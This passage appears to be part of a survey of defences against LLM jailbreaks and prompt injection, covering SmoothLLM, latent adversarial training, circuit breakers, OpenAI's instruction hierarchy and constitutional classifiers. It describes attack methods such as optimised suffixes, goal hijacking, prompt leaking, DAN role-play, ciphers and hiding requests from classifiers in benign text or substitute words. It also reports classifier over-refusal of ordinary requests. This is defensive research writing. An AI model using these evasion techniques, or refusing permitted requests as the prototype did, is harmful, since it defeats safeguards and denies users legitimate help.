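SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee is weaker than the one randomised smoothing gives for images, because it depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues prove that SmoothLLM will probably stop a suffix if changing a certain number of its characters always disables it, and they support the assumption with measurements. The theorem for randomised smoothing holds for any change below the limit, but SmoothLLM's does not cover a suffix that can survive that many character changes. Robey and colleagues also tried attacks designed with the defence in mind, and these were no stronger than the ordinary ones. But they could not apply the search to SmoothLLM directly, so they ran it against an approximation and transferred the results. The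 failure of one such attempt is limited evidence, as the perplexity filter's history shows.

SmoothLLM also takes a lot of computation, since ten copies require ten answers. Altering the prompt makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's score fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the system altered 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies. Robey and colleagues found they could avoid much of this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote came out safe.

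The influence of earlier research on SmoothLLM is unusually clear. The paper credits randomised smoothing for its design and cites the 2019 work, and its second author, Eric Wong, had published with Kolter on adversarial training for images. Robey later included SmoothLLM in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) lists six earlier language-model defences inspired by randomised smoothing and introduces another, which adds noise to the numbers representing each token. To cover more types of jailbreak, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random character changes with rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning, a change Robey and colleagues had suggested.

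### Training against altered activations

Unlike filters and votes, latent adversarial training changes the chat model itself. It brings back the search for the worst case, which ordinary training on jailbreaks had dropped. Searching for the worst text at every training step is possible but extremely slow, so the method instead searches for the worst changes to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. Activations vary smoothly, as pixel values do, so gradient methods work well on them.

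Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific aim. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Let A(x) be the activations that the request produces, and L(A(x), r) the loss when the rest of the network should go on from there to produce r. The attacker looks for a change d to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

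min over d of L(A(x) + d, h), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The developer then adjusts the network's weights, w, so that it refuses even with the activations altered in this way:

min over w of the average of L(A(x) + d, r).

The limit e makes sense again for activations, because a large enough change could make any network produce any output. Sheshadri and colleagues found d with the same several-step search that Mądry and colleagues had used on images. They altered the activations of four layers at once and mixed ordinary conversations into the training so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

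The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model in the last column had also been trained against changes to its input embeddings, the numbers a model first converts each token into.

| Attack | Original model | Further refusal training | Refusal training with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
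| Prompt rewritten by a model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening of the reply supplied by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

More refusal training alone made most of the attacks less successful but made PAIR more successful. Adding altered activations to the training lowered all four success rates, though the model scored slightly lower on a broad test of knowledge, 61.3% against 63.8%. On Llama 2 the researchers also compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model directly on optimised suffixes. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes through the network and did no better on most measures.

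Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work on altering activations in vision models, which makes the method's origin in image research explicit. It is less certain that the method protects against users' jailbreaks. None of the attacks in the table came from users, though PAIR's prompts are readable. When the researchers attacked their Llama 3 model by hand, they found it relatively hard to jailbreak but still succeeded with prompts in ordinary English. The limit may explain this. The training covers every change to the activations smaller than e, but nobody knows which written prompts produce larger changes.

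### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou and Kolter also worked on a defence that targets the harmful answer, however the attacker obtained it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attackers can write endless different prompts, but the successful ones all lead the model into similar internal states as it begins to produce something harmful. If those states no longer led to a usable answer, the developer would not have to foresee the prompts.

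The method starts with a frozen copy of the model and a second copy to train. Both process two sets of text, one with harmful answers and one with ordinary conversations and proper refusals. Let u be the frozen copy's activations on a piece of text and v those of the copy in training. The loss is

c₁ × max(0, cos(u, v)) on the harmful text, plus c₂ × ‖v − u‖ on the ordinary text.

The cosine, cos(u, v), is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the first term pushes the new model's activations on harmful text away from the original direction, while reducing the second keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were. The weights c₁ and c₂ start with all the emphasis on the first term and gradually move towards equality. A model trained this way may begin a harmful answer, but it then tends to become incoherent or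 refuse.

Gathering the harmful examples was difficult because a model with strong refusal training would process a harmful request as something to refuse. The researchers therefore deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer.

The table compares the success rates of several attacks on two versions of Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and on a model trained on suffixes with R2D2.

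| Attack | Refusal training | Training on suffixes (R2D2) | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Prompt rewritten by a model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Opening of the reply supplied by the attacker | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Changes to the input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

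Training on suffixes gave the best protection against suffixes but much less against PAIR. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same narrowness with images. Circuit breakers protected more evenly and left Mistral's score on a conversation test almost unchanged, down from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. R2D2, the model trained on suffixes, scored 6.00, though the comparison is not quite fair because it had a different fine-tuning history. On Llama 3, which refused more to begin with, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%.

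These results cover the prompts that people wrote as well as the suffixes. A perplexity filter relies on suffixes being gibberish and a vote relies on their being fragile, but users' prompts are neither. Circuit breakers act on the answer, which is harmful in either case. The method owes relatively little to image defences. Zou, Phan and colleagues trace it to representation engineering, which studies and steers a model's internal states, and to RMU, a technique for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They present it as an alternative to adversarial training, the main defence that image research had produced. Defences that stayed closer to image research were therefore more specific to suffixes and did less against persona prompts.

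Circuit breakers did worse in later tests than in the first ones. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the attack on input embeddings and succeeded every time. This attack sets the embedding values directly and needs the model's weights, so nobody could carry it out through a chat window. Zou, Phan and colleagues had themselves called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to realistic attacks, but argues that overconfident claims for new defences have held the field back since the early work on images. The result resembles an earlier one by Carlini and colleagues, who found that images could make a chat model misbehave and conjectured that text might too. A better text search appeared a month after their conjecture.

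*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) compared six automated attacks with expert human attackers who could adapt over several turns of conversation. Most earlier tests of defences had stopped after one prompt. Against four defences, the human attackers succeeded far more often than the automated attacks, and the researchers collected 537 conversations in which they succeeded. The human attackers also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model that had been trained with RMU to forget it. Circuit breakers extend RMU, but this result does not show that they fail in the same way.

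### Whether any of these defences reached a product

The papers that introduced these defences report experiments, and none reports that a company uses its method in a public chatbot. The most direct evidence from a large developer is Google's test of a perplexity filter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the results for Gemini 1.5, but they do not show that Google put the filter into service. LLM-Guard, a toolkit that application developers can install, includes a related defence, a scanner for gibberish, according to *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), but this does not show who uses it. Zou, Phan and colleagues, several of whom did the work at the company Gray Swan AI, combined circuit breakers with other controls in a version of Llama 3 named Cygnet. They report an average attack success rate of 0.8% for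 Cygnet but do not describe any service built on it.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about their filters, so their silence is only weak evidence that they don't use them. When Metz asked about the suffixes in July 2023, a Google spokesman said that Bard already had guardrails "like the ones posited by this research", without saying what they were. The computation each defence requires gives some guidance about which ones companies are likely to use. A perplexity filter needs only one pass over the prompt, while SmoothLLM would multiply the computation for every answer, though the great majority of answers go to people who are not attacking the model. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training add no computation to an answer once training is over, so the demands of running them would not have stopped a developer from adopting them. But outsiders cannot easily recognise either method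 from a model's replies, and only the developer could confirm its use.

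## Ranking instructions by who gives them

Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the user's requests and outside material such as emails all reach the model as text. This weakness became public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT's release, so users of ChatGPT did not discover it. Perplexity filters and refusal training do little to stop a fluent command that the user could legitimately have given. In April 2024 OpenAI published a defence that teaches the model to rank instructions by their source.

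### Who found prompt injection in 2022

The earliest dated report of prompt injection came from Preamble, an AI safety firm. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI about the problem on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. It kept the exchange private until 22 September, when others were already getting credit for the discovery.

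This is a company's account of its own foresight, but an earlier paper supports part of it. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) mention having reported the vulnerability to OpenAI. They submitted the paper on 5 September, before the attack was well known. Seven of the eight authors worked at Preamble, which paid for the research.

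Branch and colleagues asked GPT-3 to classify an item, then added a sentence telling it to disregard the task and give a particular wrong answer. In the example they show, GPT-3 gave the wrong answer a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the right one. They also tried 40 such prompts on smaller models that fill in a missing word. The answer apparently changed in 42.5% of cases for BERT and 67.5% for two other models. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the added words may simply have disturbed the prediction.

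The paper belongs to the research on adversarial examples. It calls the attack a handcrafted adversarial example and recommends adversarial training against such attacks. It also calls the added sentence an "injection", but it treats the result mainly as a failure of text classification and says little about whose instructions a model should follow.

About a week later Riley Goodside, who shared his experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, showed the problem to a much larger audience. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained a command, and GPT-3 obeyed the command, even when his instructions warned that the text might be written to trick it. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), posted on 12 September, dates Goodside's examples to the day before. The AI Incident Database's copy of the post dates the first tweet to 12 September, probably because of time zones.

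Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" and found that the same weakness could make GPT-3 reveal an application's hidden instructions. On 15 September a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People soon got it to repeat nonsense and threaten to overthrow the president.

Willison's post also links to the paper from Preamble's staff, and he credits a commenter on the forum Hacker News for the link. He edited the post after publishing it, so he may not have known of the paper when he named the attack. The post does not mention any research behind Goodside's examples.

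On 17 November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) turned such examples into a repeatable test in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. (Fábio Perez is not the Ethan Perez who worked on automated red teaming.) They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the application's task, from prompt leaking, in which the attacker extracts its instructions. Their program, PromptInject, assembled attacks from interchangeable parts so that others could run the same comparisons. The paper won an award at a workshop on machine-learning safety.

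### A remedy from database security

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection and hoped to borrow the remedy too. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they write the database command with a blank in it and send the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as data, even if it is worded as a command. Willison wanted OpenAI to let developers send instructions and data separately in the same way.

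A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted instructions and data separately, and that injections in the data still worked. A database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the user's text, but a language model processes everything as one sequence of tokens. By April 2023 Willison thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build the same separation into existing language models.

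*5 Years of Defending AI*, a later retrospective by Preamble, says that the company's 2022 proposal to divide text into "trusted" and "untrusted" tokens grew out of staff members' knowledge of secure coding. If so, Preamble also took its remedy from ordinary computer security, although it described the attack as an adversarial example.

Labels can work if the developer also trains the model to use them. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, describe an attempt they date to 2022. They put the user's text between tags, then fine-tuned three small versions of GPT-3 on examples in which the correct output did not follow any command inside the tags. If the task was to correct grammar, for instance, the model had to correct the command's grammar instead of obeying it. Goal hijacking succeeded 26%, 31% and 18% of the time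 on the three models before this training, and never afterwards. The tests used only five variations of each kind of attack, so they are weak evidence of how the models would have handled unfamiliar wording.

Earlier research contributed directly to this defence. Sandoval and colleagues used PromptInject for their tests and took the idea of adversarial training from a 2019 survey of attacks on language systems, but they did not publish their account until September 2025. They say their techniques influenced OpenAI's later work, but OpenAI's paper does not cite them.

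### How OpenAI taught a model the ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to an operating system that lets every program do anything. Real operating systems restrict what each program may do, and the paper cites a 1965 description of Multics and a 1974 description of Unix. It also cites the remedy for SQL injection.

Chat models already received labelled messages. The system message holds the developer's instructions, the user message holds the user's, and a tool output holds material such as search results. OpenAI's researchers gave the system message the highest privilege, followed by the user message, the model's own earlier replies and, last, tool outputs.

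Ignoring everything below the system message would protect a model from injections but make it useless, because users have to be able to ask for things. Wallace and colleagues therefore divide lower-ranked instructions into those "aligned" with the higher ones and those "misaligned" with them. The model should follow aligned instructions. It should ignore misaligned ones and carry on with its task, or refuse if it cannot sensibly continue. If a developer has set up an assistant to sell cars, for example, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned, but a request that it act as a gardening adviser is misaligned.

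The training examples show the model what to do in each case. Let s be the developer's instruction, u an instruction of lower rank, and M the answer that a model would give. The model receives s and u in separate messages, and the answer it should learn to give is

M(s and u together) if u is aligned, and M(s alone) if u is misaligned.

For aligned instructions, a language model writes a request with several parts, such as a request for a poem in Spanish of a certain length. It then splits the request into pieces, and the researchers place the pieces at different levels. The model in training must answer as if the whole request were in the system message.

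For misaligned instructions, a language model writes a system message with a rule, such as never giving legal advice, and then a user message meant to get round it. The target answer follows the rule as if the trick were absent. The researchers found some of these answers by generating responses repeatedly until another model confirmed that one obeyed the rule.

Tasks such as summarising or translating a text needed different treatment, because the model should not follow any instruction inside the text. To produce target answers, the researchers told a model to treat any such instruction as part of the text. They used GPT-4 to find and discard the answers in which the model had followed the instruction anyway. They then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning, so that it would learn to behave as if the warning were there.

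For web browsing, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it when the instructions it inserted into search results confused the target. The model in training had to give the answer it would have given without those instructions. This version of the hierarchy treats every instruction on a web page as misaligned, a simplification the researchers say they may refine.

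### The gains, and the doubtful one on jailbreaks

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained similarly without them. Resistance improved on all the main tests, by up to 63% for attempts to extract the system message. Training also worked much better than writing the ranking into the system message and asking the model to follow it.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" left some attacks out of the training, including attempts to extract passwords and injections through tools other than the browser, to test whether the model would also resist attacks it had not been trained on. Resistance to the omitted attacks rose by up to 34%, and resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%.

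The jailbreak result is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper says that the training contained no jailbreak data, but it describes a training example in which a user tells the model to become DAN and the model learns to refuse. Some of the test prompts came from the Jailbreak Chat website, so the model had probably seen similar ones in training.

The appendix also states that the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, the position the model had been trained to give the highest priority. If that is accurate, ranking users below developers cannot explain the improvement. The model may instead have learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack. Consistent with this, it refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often than the comparison model did.

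A ranking can still help against jailbreaks if the developer has written a safety rule in a message that outranks the user's. Many jailbreaks conflict with the model's training rather than with any earlier instruction, as Wallace and colleagues note, so without such a rule the ranking gives the model no reason to refuse.

### From the 2024 paper to models of 2026

OpenAI soon made a ranking part of its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, sets out a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Instructions in tool outputs and quoted text count as information by default and carry no authority. Sandoval and colleagues name GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, as a model that uses this ranking.

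In the 2024 paper, a system message could come only from the developer of an application. OpenAI has since given developers a separate message type, ranked below the system message and above the user's. This lets OpenAI put rules in the system message that developers may not override.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, define the four-level ranking exactly. Let B₀ be every possible response, and let C₁ to C₄ be the sets of responses acceptable to the system, developer, user and tool messages. Working down the ranking,

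Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for answers in Spanish, the model must choose a response that satisfies both messages. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's message. If the user asks for the PIN and for Spanish in the same message, a sensible assistant would refuse in Spanish, but the formula, taken literally, would have the model ignore the request for Spanish too.

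Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks with a rule that a short program can check, such as never printing a certain word. A second model, without safety training, wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tested the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the result to revise it, up to a fixed number of attempts. GPT-5-Mini then trained on the final message, and the process repeated.

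This restores much of what training on a list of jailbreaks had lost, because the search for attacks runs against the current model throughout training, as in Mądry and colleagues' method for images. The checking program also provides a definite test of success, which chat usually lacks. There is still no guarantee, because the attacker can search only as well as a language model can. The researchers left jailbreaks out of the training tasks because no simple program can judge them.

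The table gives some of OpenAI's results. In the first four rows, the score is the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. Tensor Trust is an online game in which players wrote both the attacks and the defences.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers who adapted to the model | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Tensor Trust, developer against user | 76% | 91% |
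| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tensor Trust tasks changed to remove the conflict, handled correctly | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

The average across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This result supports the 2024 claim about jailbreaks better than the original test did, because the policy gave the model a higher-ranked rule to enforce. The human attackers still succeeded almost 12% of the time, and the answers became slightly less popular. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, though outside researchers designed some of them, including Tensor Trust.

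*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published method had trained models on a ranking of more than three or four levels, and proposes a method with five. The method penalises the model more heavily for disobeying higher-ranked instructions. One of its rules, "no write up", is another term borrowed from computer security, and stops a less trusted source from altering something more trusted.

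### What the defence owed to research

Research identified the weakness first, though only by about a week if judged by publication date. OpenAI had known about it for four months by then. It is less clear who first developed the defence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* calls OpenAI's hierarchy the first response based on training, but OpenAI's own paper cites an earlier one, StruQ, from February 2024. StruQ trained a model to ignore every instruction in the user's input, so it had only two levels and made no exception for requests aligned with the higher one. David Wagner, who co-wrote StruQ, had worked with Carlini in 2017 on breaking detectors for adversarial examples. Willison, a software developer, had asked for instructions to be separated from data on the day he named the attack.

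There is good evidence that Wallace and colleagues drew on two different fields. They make plain that the idea of privilege came from computer security. Their method of producing attacks came at least partly from research on language models. In describing how they trained the attacking model, they cite the 2019 paper on trigger strings and the 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and others on automated red teaming as sources for the method itself, and their use of reinforcement learning closely resembles the 2022 experiments.

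Eric Wallace was the first author of both the trigger paper and the hierarchy paper, so he brought experience of attacking language models to the team at OpenAI. This does not show that the hierarchy grew out of the trigger paper, which was about finding strings that changed a model's output and did not consider whose instructions deserved priority. Nikhil Kandpal co-wrote both the trigger paper and *IH-Challenge*, which also uses automated search, with a model as the attacker.

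OpenAI would probably have built some ranking without this research. Goodside's examples were public and easy to repeat, and the Twitter bot showed what could happen to a customer's product. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to be confident he could secure such software before committing to release any. A company that sells access to its models cannot ignore customers with that concern, especially once assistants can read email and act on it. The labelled messages already existed, and ranking them is an obvious next step for anyone who has used a computer with an administrator account.

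Models may also pick up a ranking without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, argues that models learn it from ordinary conversation logs, because the instructions in system messages are almost always obeyed there. But many recent logs come from models that developers had already trained to respect the ranking, so those logs aren't evidence that models would learn it without such training.

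Demand alone did not produce a quick solution. OpenAI's paper came almost two years after Preamble's email, and the simpler remedies had failed within the first week of public discussion. Warnings in the prompt did not stop Goodside's attacks, and a GPT-3 model with separate inputs was still vulnerable. Developers needed examples that taught a model when to obey a lower-ranked instruction and when to ignore it, and tests using attacks the model had not been trained on. Language-model researchers had methods for both, though much of the test material came from players of online games and from users' jailbreaks. Without that research, OpenAI would probably still have had a ranking by about 2024, but it would have trained its model on fewer kinds of attack and known less in advance about where the ranking would fail.

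## Classifiers that screen what goes in and comes out

OpenAI was already running a separate filter beside ChatGPT on the day users began to jailbreak it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it was using its Moderation API to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and that it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and raise some false alarms. The filter was a safety classifier, a model that scores the text going into or coming out of a chat model. Because the classifier is separate, it can still block an answer when a jailbreak gets past the chat model's refusals. OpenAI took the idea from content moderation, which websites practised long before chat models existed.

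### From comment filters to a moderation model

Websites that publish readers' comments need to find the abusive ones among many harmless ones. Researchers had published automatic detectors of hate speech by 2013, and Jigsaw, a part of Google, later offered Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

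*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's classifier, built from a small GPT model. It scores text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with extra scores for the most serious forms of the first three. On 10 August 2022, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov and colleagues) announced that developers could use the classifier for free on text generated through OpenAI's API.

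Harmful text was hard to collect because it was rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The researchers therefore had the current classifier score a large sample of real traffic. They sent people the texts it rated as probably harmful and those it was least sure about, along with some chosen at random. About 40% of these texts belonged to at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. For categories with almost no examples, the researchers used GPT-3 to write some.

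Research on adversarial examples influenced how OpenAI tested the classifier. Markov and colleagues cite Szegedy's 2013 paper and its follow-up as evidence that a model may rely on irrelevant features, and they looked for such features in their own model. Staff who attacked it found that it treated the # sign as evidence of hate, because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The researchers added examples to correct this and planned an interface for future attackers, inspired partly by Redwood's. They also admitted that the classifier handled typing errors and deliberately disguised text poorly.

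The classifier had a larger gap as a defence against jailbreaks, because none of its categories covered practical help with a crime. Polite instructions for hotwiring a car would contain nothing it was trained to find. This probably helps explain why the tool did so little against the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues tested. OpenAI has since released a successor based on GPT-4o. The new classifier accepts images and, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, detects additional kinds of harm.

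### A second model to vet prompts

Six days after ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (2022) that a second language model should judge every prompt before ChatGPT received it. If the second model judged a prompt unsafe, the user would get an error message. Armstrong and Gorman tested this with a persona prompt that asked ChatGPT to play Eliezer Yudkowsky as a suspicious safety researcher and say whether a given prompt was safe. It caught the jailbreaks they tried, including requests disguised as poems and stories.

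Armstrong and Gorman gave a 95% chance that somebody would break this exact version within a week, and readers soon did in the comments. Some used prompt injection, writing prompts that imitated the evaluator's own instructions. Others gave the Yudkowsky character a motive for approving dangerous requests. The evaluator also rejected harmless prompts, including one asking for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday. One reader guessed that running it might double the cost of each query.

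One reader reported fewer false alarms after replacing Yudkowsky in the prompt with an unnamed AI researcher and no longer asking for an explanation. Another proposed ignoring the written answer and comparing the model's probability of "yes" with a threshold, which would have made the evaluator an ordinary classifier with adjustable strictness. A third had independently written a similar prompt to check both users' messages and ChatGPT's answers.

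The proposal shows how quickly users' jailbreaks could lead to the idea of a separate screen. Armstrong and Gorman began with those jailbreaks and cited no research on moderation. They and their readers knew more about AI safety than most people, but the idea needed no special theory. One commenter noticed that ChatGPT sent each request to a moderation model and pointed out that OpenAI already had a version of the idea. It was much harder to build a screen that was cheap to run, difficult to fool and unlikely to block harmless requests, such as those about birthday parties.

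### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic published a far more developed screen in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Each is a language model fine-tuned for this single task.

The developer first writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the classifiers should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The permitted categories are meant to stop the classifiers from treating every mention of chemistry as an attack. When a new danger appears, the developer can revise the list and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

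A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and reword the examples or disguise them with known jailbreak methods. A model also receives descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks, some spread over several turns. The researchers add harmless requests collected from contractors so the classifiers also learn what normal use is like.

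The input classifier evaluates the whole prompt. It learns to block harmful requests and attempts to set up a code with the chat model that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the prompt. After each token the chat model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this probability exceeds a threshold.

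Stopping an answer is final, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Let zₖ be the classifier's raw score after k tokens, and let σ be the function that turns a score into a probability. In training, Sharma and colleagues used

pₖ = (1 − c) × σ(zₖ) + c × max over j ≤ k of σ(zⱼ).

At every token, they compared pₖ with the correct label for the whole answer. At first c was 0, so every token's score contributed to training. Over the first three-quarters of training, c rose to 1, and the classifier learned not to give any token in a harmless answer a high score, since a single high score would cut the answer off. Starting with c at 1 could have made training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would have affected the weights.

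### Testing by people and by machine

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme run with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security faults. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

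Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. No attack in the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. The most successful attacks reworded the questions to sound harmless, or got the model to give long answers that happened to score well. Sharma and colleagues concluded that these attackers had exploited the grading more than the classifiers.

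The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that many requests makes a filter much harder to jailbreak, but also impossible to sell. The researchers therefore built a second version, with more categories of permitted content and smaller classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons.

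The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks from 86% to under 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement, puts the lower figure at 4.4%. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training, so the 86% doesn't measure how often a typical jailbreak succeeds. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. With the wider set of rules from the bounty programme, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

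Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the filter, giving it written instructions, which is close to what Armstrong and Gorman proposed. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and needed less computation than any of the three versions tested.

The bounty programme therefore tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Human attackers had another chance in a public challenge, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The system held out for five days, according to the summary of Anthropic's announcement. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts between them. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers and role-play, both of which users had tried on ChatGPT in its first week.

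Willison was disappointed that the bounty programme had set a universal jailbreak as its goal, because an attack that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without training would need reliable answers at many stages of making a weapon, and could not tell which answers were wrong. They assume, for illustration, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each stage. If there are ten independent stages, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

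The stages of a real project are not independent, and an attacker might fill a gap from a textbook or try again with another jailbreak. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who already know most of what they need. Universality better measures the danger from novices, which Anthropic's researchers were mainly trying to reduce.

### A hundred false alarms for every attack

A company has to apply its classifiers to everybody, although hardly anybody is attacking. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Among 100,000 requests, it will flag the one attack, if it works perfectly, and about 100 harmless ones. In general, let q be the share of requests that are attacks, h the share of attacks that the classifier catches, and a the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of flagged requests that really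 are attacks is

qh ÷ (qh + (1 − q)a).

With the numbers above, this share is just under 1%. Catching every attack instead of nine in ten would hardly change it, but halving the false-alarm rate would almost double it. At the prototype's refusal rate of 44%, there would be about 44,000 false alarms for each attack. An increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points would still mean about 380 for each attack.

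Developers therefore often decide how many false alarms they can accept, then see how many attacks they can catch within that limit. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds this way, using collections of harmless requests. The arithmetic also makes it risky to punish users automatically. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says the company typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts only in very few cases. OpenAI suggests that developers who use its moderation models either filter a flagged request or send it for review.

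A flag can also send the request to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. The first classifier can then raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags do not block the answer.

### Anthropic's cheaper successor

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a cascade at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first attacked the earlier design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model answer in innocent-sounding substitute words, which the output classifier missed because it did not have access to the prompt.

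These disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer as it appears, together with the prompt. In tests with human attackers, the older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. That is about half the rate, though two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the older design, taking an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

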